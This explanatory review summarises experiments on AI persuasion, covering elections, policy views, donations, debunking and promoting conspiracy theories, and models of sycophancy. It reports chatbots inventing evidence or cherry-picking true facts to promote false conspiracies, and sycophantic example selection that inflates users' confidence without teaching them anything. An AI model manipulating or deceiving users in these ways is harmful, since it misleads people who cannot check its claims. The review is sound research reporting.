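A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled human would achieve in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They randomly matched participants with an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. The conversations covered ten UK policy positions and typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to use facts.

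The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. They held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best to compete against the AI. They paid £140 an hour for canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best in each of the selected groups won £1,000.

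| Persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI changed opinions by about 13 points. Its 4.6-point lead over the debaters comes from pooling three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points, which is the figure to compare with the 4.1-point lead after coaching.

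Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the averages hid a few people who could match the AI, and found none. The most persuasive person was a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes exceptional people harder to spot, but they found no convincing exception in a second analysis without this adjustment either. The AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten policy positions. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

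### Why the AI won

Two interventions tested where the AI's lead came from. In the first, the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

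In the second intervention, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters' replies. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words and began almost at once. The restricted AI wrote about 55 words per reply and had to wait about 92 seconds. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

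Message for message, the AI was about as persuasive as coached debating champions. It beat them because it could immediately write five times as much. It probably hadn't found a better argument or subtler technique than the humans, because it could have used that in short messages too. Its advantage didn't come from longer conversations either, since people talked with the slow and fast versions for about the same number of turns.

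The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Long, instant messages contain more claims, but they also give the reader less time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation. When they restricted the AI, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it had understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

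The number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a conversation is, though. The coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation and were just as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. Perhaps they argued each claim more effectively or chose better ones. It is also unclear why extra claims help. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, in which event even a long list of bad arguments would sway them.

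Manipulative technique also seems to be a poor guide to an AI's influence in more everyday conversations. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people discuss practical questions with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some groups the chatbot secretly pursued another aim, which could be good or bad for the user. Automated tests for manipulative language did not predict how far people's beliefs moved. Either the tactics had little effect, or the tests don't detect the ones that work.

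### Voters in three elections

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than opinions about candidates, whom voters already know well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change opinions about candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. People placed themselves on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other), exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, and then placed themselves on the scale again.

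These election experiments had no neutral chat for comparison. The main result is the gap between people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate and people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. As with Cheng and colleagues' two chatbots, the gap doesn't show how much each chatbot contributed, so it is not comparable with the 10-point effects in the British studies.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots | Gap when they avoided facts |
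|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some chatbots to argue without facts and evidence, so the last column is more direct evidence that facts matter than the correlations in the British study. These chatbots changed opinions less than half as much as those allowed to use facts in Canada, and less than a quarter as much in Poland. Some of that difference may have come from forcing the chatbots to argue in an unnatural way. In Poland, chatbots that did not tailor their arguments to the person were about as persuasive as those that did, which is consistent with the small effect of personalisation in Britain.

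The American effect may have been so much smaller because nearly every American had a firm view of Donald Trump by late 2024, which would leave a chatbot little room to change opinions. A small experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, there was a 22.7-point gap between those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it and those who talked to one arguing against it.

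Most of the American effect came from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. According to Waldron, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. An advertisement takes much less of the viewer's time than a conversation, so a fair comparison for a campaign would also include how many people each reaches.

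A referee who reviewed an earlier draft, *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues*, pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 on such a scale might not affect how someone votes. The participants' answers about voting suggest that some did change sides. In Canada, people who talked to the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre. The figure for Poilievre was 9.8, and in the United States the figures were 3.1 for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked how the participants voted.

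Lin and colleagues also checked the chatbots' claims, most of which were accurate. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, attribute this difference to gaps in the models' knowledge. Gordon Pennycook, one of Lin's co-authors, compares it to the finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information, which models might have picked up from their training text.

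### How long the change lasts

Part of the effect lasts for at least a month. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original change a month later. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a similar time.

The 2026 study followed people for much longer. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants who had discussed policy with an AI or a human rated the same statements again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

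| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, which is still statistically significant but would matter only in a very close contest. The results are also evidence against the idea that people accept an AI's long messages without thinking and quickly forget them. If they did, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'.

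For a campaign, the timing of a conversation may matter as much as its immediate effect, because a change of opinion that fades over several months can still decide a vote held the following week.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in donations. They gave each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to give and larger gifts from those who did.

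About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people gave. But the charity kept the first donations, so a persuader who needs only one decision does not need to change someone's mind for long. People may be harder to persuade when they could lose more than a pound.

### Objections and replies

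Participants in these experiments may have reported the opinions they thought the researchers wanted. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But a wish to please the researchers doesn't easily explain several results. It should have had the same effect whether or not the chatbot used facts, and whether its messages were long or short, because participants only needed to know which side the chatbot was on. The donations cost participants real money, and few people would still be trying to please a researcher 5 to 10 months later.

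The previous reply applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. If some participants overstated their agreement out of politeness right after the chat, the immediate figure of 12.9 points is too high, and some of the later decline is politeness wearing off rather than people changing their minds back. The studies can't separate these two explanations for the decline. Politeness is less likely to explain the AI's lead over human persuaders, because participants in both groups had the same reason to be polite.

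All of the conversations were in text, which favours a machine that can write 300 words in an instant. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. Speaking would therefore narrow the gap in speed, and the results with a slowed-down AI suggest that its lead comes from speed. Face-to-face persuaders can also use their manner and reputation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, but they reply that other large studies found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages, and none from adding sympathetic listening to video conversations. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might do better.

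Nobody argued the other side during these conversations. In a real campaign, a voter who hears from one party's chatbot may also hear from the other's, or from a colleague who disagrees. Vargiu and Nai raise this objection, and none of the studies resolves it. Two equally persuasive AIs might cancel each other out, or the last one to speak might have more influence. Opponents can also attack the chatbot instead of its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at talking people out of economic misconceptions when researchers had described it as politically biased.

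The objection with the largest practical consequences is that most voters will not spend 14 minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot unless they are paid, as the participants were. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, yet stayed for seven on average. But these people had already signed up for a paid survey and passed a writing test. Rand also thinks it is hard to get people to talk to the chatbot in the first place.

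If 1% of voters had such a conversation and each moved 10 points in the same direction, average opinion in the electorate would shift by a tenth of a point. The effect would be much larger if people repeatedly met the same slant in a chatbot they already used for other things. Experiments have hardly begun to test this. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. They reported after each conversation how far their opinion had changed, but the study had no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed without the AI.

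## Whether AI persuades better with the truth

The more persuasive chatbots in the political experiments tended to make more false claims. But experiments on opinions can't show whether AI persuades people more easily of true things than of false ones.

Evidence changes people's minds, and true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones. This is a reason to hope that AI persuades better with the truth, and that people's beliefs will on the whole become more accurate as they talk to AI more. But this reasoning holds only if people can tell real evidence from invented evidence, or if the AI gives them only real evidence.

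Conspiracy theories are a good test case because most of the popular ones are false. In these experiments, people rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that a theory is true. A change in belief is therefore also a change in confidence, and a person who becomes less confident in a false theory has a more accurate belief.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) raised the hope that AI persuades better with the truth. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as the desire for certainty, which would make believers resistant to facts. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had never heard good enough counterevidence. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a general rebuttal may address neither person's reasons.

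Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated how strongly they believed it. The model then tried to talk them out of the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

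Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later, these participants' belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

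These point figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* alerted readers of the journal Science in 2026 that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but belief still fell by about 20% of its starting level, and the effect remained after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

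One result is weak evidence that AI persuades better with the truth. About 25 participants, or 1%, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and the AI did not reduce their belief in it. With so few people, the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Costello and colleagues left open whether an AI could argue just as persuasively for a false claim.

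### What changed their minds

*Just the facts* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The AI still reduced belief when it was brief, when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, and when it offered information without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

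*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, supports this. It compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a bare statement that the participant's belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than the statement did, and by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat. A month later the effect had shrunk by about half, mostly because belief had also fallen in the control group. Among participants who had discussed their theory, average belief was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after and 70 a month later.

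People did not need to think that an impartial machine was giving them the facts to be persuaded. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that clearly showed they thought it was human.

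In a later experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the label did matter. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that, compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points more when people thought they were talking to an AI and 13.8 points more when they thought they were talking to a human. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If these people were also harder to persuade, excluding them exaggerated the human label's effect, although they had started with about the same level of belief as the others. The AI had the same instructions under both labels, so the label can add to the effect of the arguments but doesn't replace them.

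*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations tailored to their values reduced belief about as much as conversations tailored to the information behind their claims.

If AI persuades people through evidence, it should persuade them less when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with an AI about conspiracy theories surrounding these events reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with an unrelated chat, about half the reduction for older theories. The conversations also reduced belief more than a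 list of the known facts did. In the Trump conversations, the AI used fewer factual arguments than it did for older theories and more often advised people to wait until more was known.

The smaller effect fits the idea that evidence matters, but the studies being compared had different participants. Investigators also released more information about Kirk's killer than about the man who shot at Trump, yet the two effects were nearly the same size.

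### Arguing for the conspiracy

All of these studies had the AI argue against the theory. To find out whether truth gives an AI an advantage, researchers also have to let it argue for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory.

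People who were unsure could move in either direction. If the researchers had compared believers with sceptics, any difference could have come from the kind of people in each group. The researchers fact-checked the theories and classed 91% as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third added an instruction to use only accurate information, and the fourth tested four newer models from different companies. The researchers allowed the AI to make up evidence in every experiment except the third.

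| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

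In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. The safeguards on the standard GPT-4o had almost no effect, because it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Claude, Gemini and Grok moved people further in both directions, perhaps partly because these newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation. Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini at refuting them, but both effects averaged about 20 points across the three models.

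When the researchers told the fourth of the newer models, GPT-5.2, to argue for the theory, however, it argued against it in most conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

No group in these experiments had a neutral chat. The researchers left it out because beliefs had barely changed after such chats in earlier studies, and changes that small could not explain effects of 12 points or more in opposite directions.

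### How people rated the AI that misled them

In the first two experiments, people gave higher ratings to the AI that made false arguments for the theory than to the AI that argued against it, so they lacked the partial protection that finding the false arguments weak would have given them later. In the first experiment, they scored the strength of its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the other AI, and said that it gave them more new information (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1). They also found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading one.

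People probably gave these ratings for reasons other than a preference for falsehoods. Participants had chosen theories that they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against one was challenging their judgement. An AI that doesn't have to tell the truth can also more easily make surprising claims, which are more likely to be new to people. Whatever the reason, people can't tell which AI is misleading them by how good its argument seems.

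Large changes did seem more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Some of this gap may be due to the 0-to-100 scale. People started at 55 on average, so they could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45, and someone who started at 65 could not have risen by 40.

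### Correcting the false belief

After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information. In a second conversation, an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the study. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points lower.

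False beliefs acquired from an AI are evidently not hard to correct right away. But these participants received an explicit warning that they had been misled, then a rebuttal written with access to the whole earlier conversation. People misled by a chatbot outside an experiment usually get neither. Because the researchers corrected everyone before they left, the experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted or whether a correction a month later would have worked as well.

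### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while it remained about as good at refuting them. This is the best support for the idea that true claims have more evidence behind them, because an AI limited to the facts has much more to say against most conspiracy theories than for them.

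The instruction reduced the AI's effect in two ways. In 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, often because it started setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, the AI argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, roughly 64% of its earlier effect. By these figures, each change accounts for about half of the reduction.

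An instruction like this protects people only if whoever controls the AI wants to give it, and a campaign that wants to spread a false story would leave it out. A company can also build a similar limit into the model itself. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, even when the researchers told it to promote a theory. The other three companies' models had no such limit, although they were among the most advanced available at the time, so the limit does not come automatically with greater ability.

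### Misleading people with true facts

The AI told to be accurate still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Even without that instruction, about three-quarters of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were not false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

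True facts can be used to support a false claim, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. The US government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, NASA appears to have erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk, and the astronauts' photographs show a black sky without stars. Someone who hears only these facts might well become suspicious. An honest account would add that copies of the broadcast survive, that cameras set for a sunlit surface can't pick up faint stars, and that laboratories in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

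Costello, Pelrine and colleagues describe this as a difference between the local truth of each claim and the global truth of the conclusion. A fact-checker who went through the Moon argument sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct. To see the problem, a reader has to know what the AI left out. Even someone who reasons correctly can be misled by selected facts if they don't realise that anyone has selected them, as the next section explains.

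### Where the hopeful argument fails

The hopeful argument holds up fairly well in claiming that evidence changes minds, including those of committed believers, and that there is usually more evidence for the truth. But it wrongly assumes that people can tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation. People responded to anything that looked like a relevant fact, so an AI allowed to invent facts was no less persuasive when it argued for a falsehood. An honest AI can only say what is true, but listeners who can't check the claims have little protection from a dishonest one.

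The people in these experiments may have been especially easy to mislead because they were all unsure about the conspiracy theory. In the experiments on reasoning questions, the truth mainly protected people who were confident and right. An engineer who knows why aircraft leave trails of condensation should be harder to convince that the trails are chemicals for controlling people, but nobody has yet tested whether an AI can persuade firm sceptics of a conspiracy theory as easily as it persuades the undecided. General education gave only slight protection in the 2026 experiments, so any protection from knowledge probably depends on knowing about the particular subject.

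Time to check might help as well. The conversations with GPT-4o typically lasted between five and six minutes, and participants gave their ratings immediately afterwards. Someone who later looks for an invented document and can't find it has a reason to doubt the rest, though checking works much less well against a misleading selection of true facts. People also have to want to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying its answers made them more sceptical.

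Hearing from an opposing source could also favour the truth. In the fourth experiment, everyone had the corrective conversation, including the people whom the AI had talked out of their theory. The correction reversed the effect of the arguments for the theories but not of those against them. But the second AI had instructions to correct false claims. Another persuader with permission to invent evidence might have undone the accurate beliefs just as easily.

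Arguing for the truth had its clearest advantage in what people said they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points, a change that could be due to chance. Gemini had no clear effect.

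People may privately believe a claim but not post it, because they would be embarrassed if it turned out to be false. This would slow the spread of false beliefs, but it wouldn't help someone who is alone with a misleading chatbot. The posts were imaginary, so the experiment can't show how many people would really have shared them.

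## Why constant agreement can raise confidence without knowledge

The chatbots in the last two sections argued for positions that researchers had mostly chosen. In everyday use, a chatbot often starts from what the user already thinks. Someone who asks whether films are getting longer may get a list of long recent films, while someone who asks whether they are getting shorter may get a list of short ones, and every film on both lists can be real. In two mathematical models from February 2026, replies selected this way can make people surer of their beliefs without teaching them anything, even if they reason correctly from what they see.

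### Examples that fit the user's guess

In the model by Batista and Griffiths, a user wants to know which of several hypotheses is true. She has seen some data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She tells a chatbot one hypothesis, h*, and it replies with a new example, d₁.

An impartial chatbot would ignore h* and draw its example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), which means that it gives the kind of example she would expect to see if h* were true. The user takes the example for an impartial one and updates her beliefs with Bayes' rule. For several hypotheses, the rule is:

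p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses. It is the probability of seeing d₁ according to the user's own beliefs.

Now take many users who start with the same beliefs, and suppose that they state each hypothesis as often as they think it likely, so that 30% of them state a hypothesis they all consider 30% likely. The chatbot then gives the example d₁ with probability Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀), which is the same sum. To find the users' average new belief in h, multiply the belief that each example leads to by the probability of that example, and add up the results. The two sums cancel, which leaves:

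average new belief in h = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

This last sum runs over all possible examples, whose probabilities under h add up to 1, so the average belief after the reply is the same as before it. The chatbot's examples appear exactly as often as the users already expected, so the users as a group learn nothing from them.

Individual users still change their minds and become more confident. Suppose 100 people each think rule A is 60% likely and rule B is 40% likely, so 60 tell the chatbot the rule is A and 40 tell it the rule is B. Type X makes up 80% of the examples under A and 20% under B, and the rest are type Y.

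| Example from the chatbot | Users who get it | New belief in A | Confidence in the rule they now favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 56 | 86% | 86% |
| Y | 44 | 27% | 73% |
| Average | | 60% | 80% |

Average belief in A has stayed at 60%, but people's average confidence in the rule they favour has risen from 60% to 80%. If the conversations go on long enough, about 60 users will end up almost certain of A and about 40 almost certain of B. This happens whichever rule is true, because the calculation doesn't depend on the truth. If A were true and the chatbot impartial, 80 of the 100 users would get an X, and average belief in A would rise to 74% after one example and keep rising.

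Whether average belief changes depends on what users tell the chatbot. If all 100 instead named the rule they thought more likely, the chatbot would draw every example from A, and average belief in A would rise to 74% even if B were true. The users would still have learned nothing about which rule was right. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would not change her beliefs.

### Positive testing

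Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Participants could propose other sets of three, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they thought they knew it. Only 6 people were right the first time, though 21 eventually found it.

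Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and tried 8, 10, 12. Psychologists call this positive testing, which means looking for cases that should fit if one's hypothesis is true. It fails here because every set that fits the narrow rule also fits the broad one, so the answer is always yes. Trying 3, 10, 11 would have shown that the narrow rule was wrong.

Positive testing is often sensible, though. A woman who suspects that shellfish gives her a rash will learn more by eating shellfish than by eating a food she doesn't suspect. If no rash appears, her hypothesis is probably wrong. Positive testing misleads people mainly when their hypothesis is a special case of the truth, and even then they can try a different test. A chatbot that supplies only examples that fit their hypothesis does the positive testing for them, and they may not notice that it has chosen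 the examples.

### The experiment with 2, 4, 6

In the experiment from the first section, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and changed Wason's rule to "all three numbers are even". Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and then two more sets from a GPT-5.1 chatbot, rather than proposing their own. After each set, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. All the sets were supposed to fit the true rule, so the chatbots differed only in which true examples they showed and how they talked.

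One chatbot had instructions to pick sets that matched the participant's latest guess, and another to pick sets that contradicted it. If the guess was "increases by 2", the first might show 8, 10, 12, and the second might show 2, 8, 14. A third took its sets from a fixed list of random even numbers, and a fourth had no instructions about how to choose.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last guess |
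|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the default chatbot, about 94% of people ended with a wrong rule and were on average slightly surer than when they began. Here the rise in confidence shows growing overconfidence, because the puzzle has a correct answer that almost nobody found.

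The increase was small, however, and came after only two extra examples. Most of the gap between the default and random chatbots came from people who saw random numbers losing confidence. They had good reason to, since about 70% of them also failed to find the rule. The default chatbot mainly kept people from seeing evidence that would have made them doubt their guess.

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but none about which examples to choose. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the default chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples, rather than praise, kept people from finding the rule.

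The default chatbot, GPT-5.1, may also have confirmed the participant's guess without aiming to please, by testing it the way it would test a guess of its own. *Failing to Falsify* and *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) both study LLMs that play such games themselves, and the second found that LLMs relying more on positive tests succeed less often. Batista and Griffiths offer other explanations, including that the model treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, or had learned in training that people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the effect on the participant is the same.

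Contrary to prediction, people whose chatbot contradicted them did not find the rule significantly more often than people whose chatbot confirmed their guesses (14.1% against 8.4%). Surprisingly, contradiction also worked less well than random numbers, possibly because the contradicting examples still followed patterns. The set 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "even numbers going up in equal steps", whereas a random set can rule out both.

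Uneven dropout is another weakness. In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People who were stuck may have been more likely to leave, which would make the random numbers look more helpful than they were. Even if 16% of the random group had left without a final guess and all of them had failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

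A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no control group working without a chatbot. Nobody tested their own numbers, as Wason's participants did, so the experiment doesn't show whether the default chatbot was worse than no AI. People working alone also tend to test numbers that fit their guess, and they might have done just as badly. The puzzle was also well suited to the model, because a typical guess was a special case of the true rule.

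### A model of delusional spiralling

The second model was prompted by news reports of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, a pattern researchers call delusional spiralling. The reports don't show how common this is or what caused it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use LLMs, points out that such reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, describe the earlier evidence as mostly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations.

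Chat logs don't establish cause either. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. However, most of these people came to the study through a support group for those who felt AI had harmed them, and the study didn't compare them with similar people who used chatbots and stayed well. Something outside the conversation could also have affected what users wrote next.

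The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the model, by Chandra and colleagues. A simulated user is unsure which of two opposing claims is true, for example whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. Each round of the conversation has three steps:

1. The user states a view.
2. The bot gathers some facts and selects one to report.
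3. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule.

The bot's sycophancy rate is the share of rounds in which it picks the reply that best supports the view the user has just stated. In the other rounds, it picks its reply impartially. This bot can be limited to facts about the real world, whereas Batista and Griffiths' chatbot generates examples from the user's hypothesis.

Each fact in the model is weak evidence, with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, so a user who believes the bot is impartial multiplies her odds by 1.5 for every supporting fact and divides them by 1.5 for every opposing one. If she starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and sees 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones, her odds rise to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. That is just over 99% confidence, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic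 spiral when the claim is false.

An impartial bot rarely moves anyone that far toward the false claim, because only 40% of its facts support that claim. Now suppose a user states the false claim and the bot can choose between two true facts. Both facts favour the truth in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, the bot can support her mistake without saying anything false.

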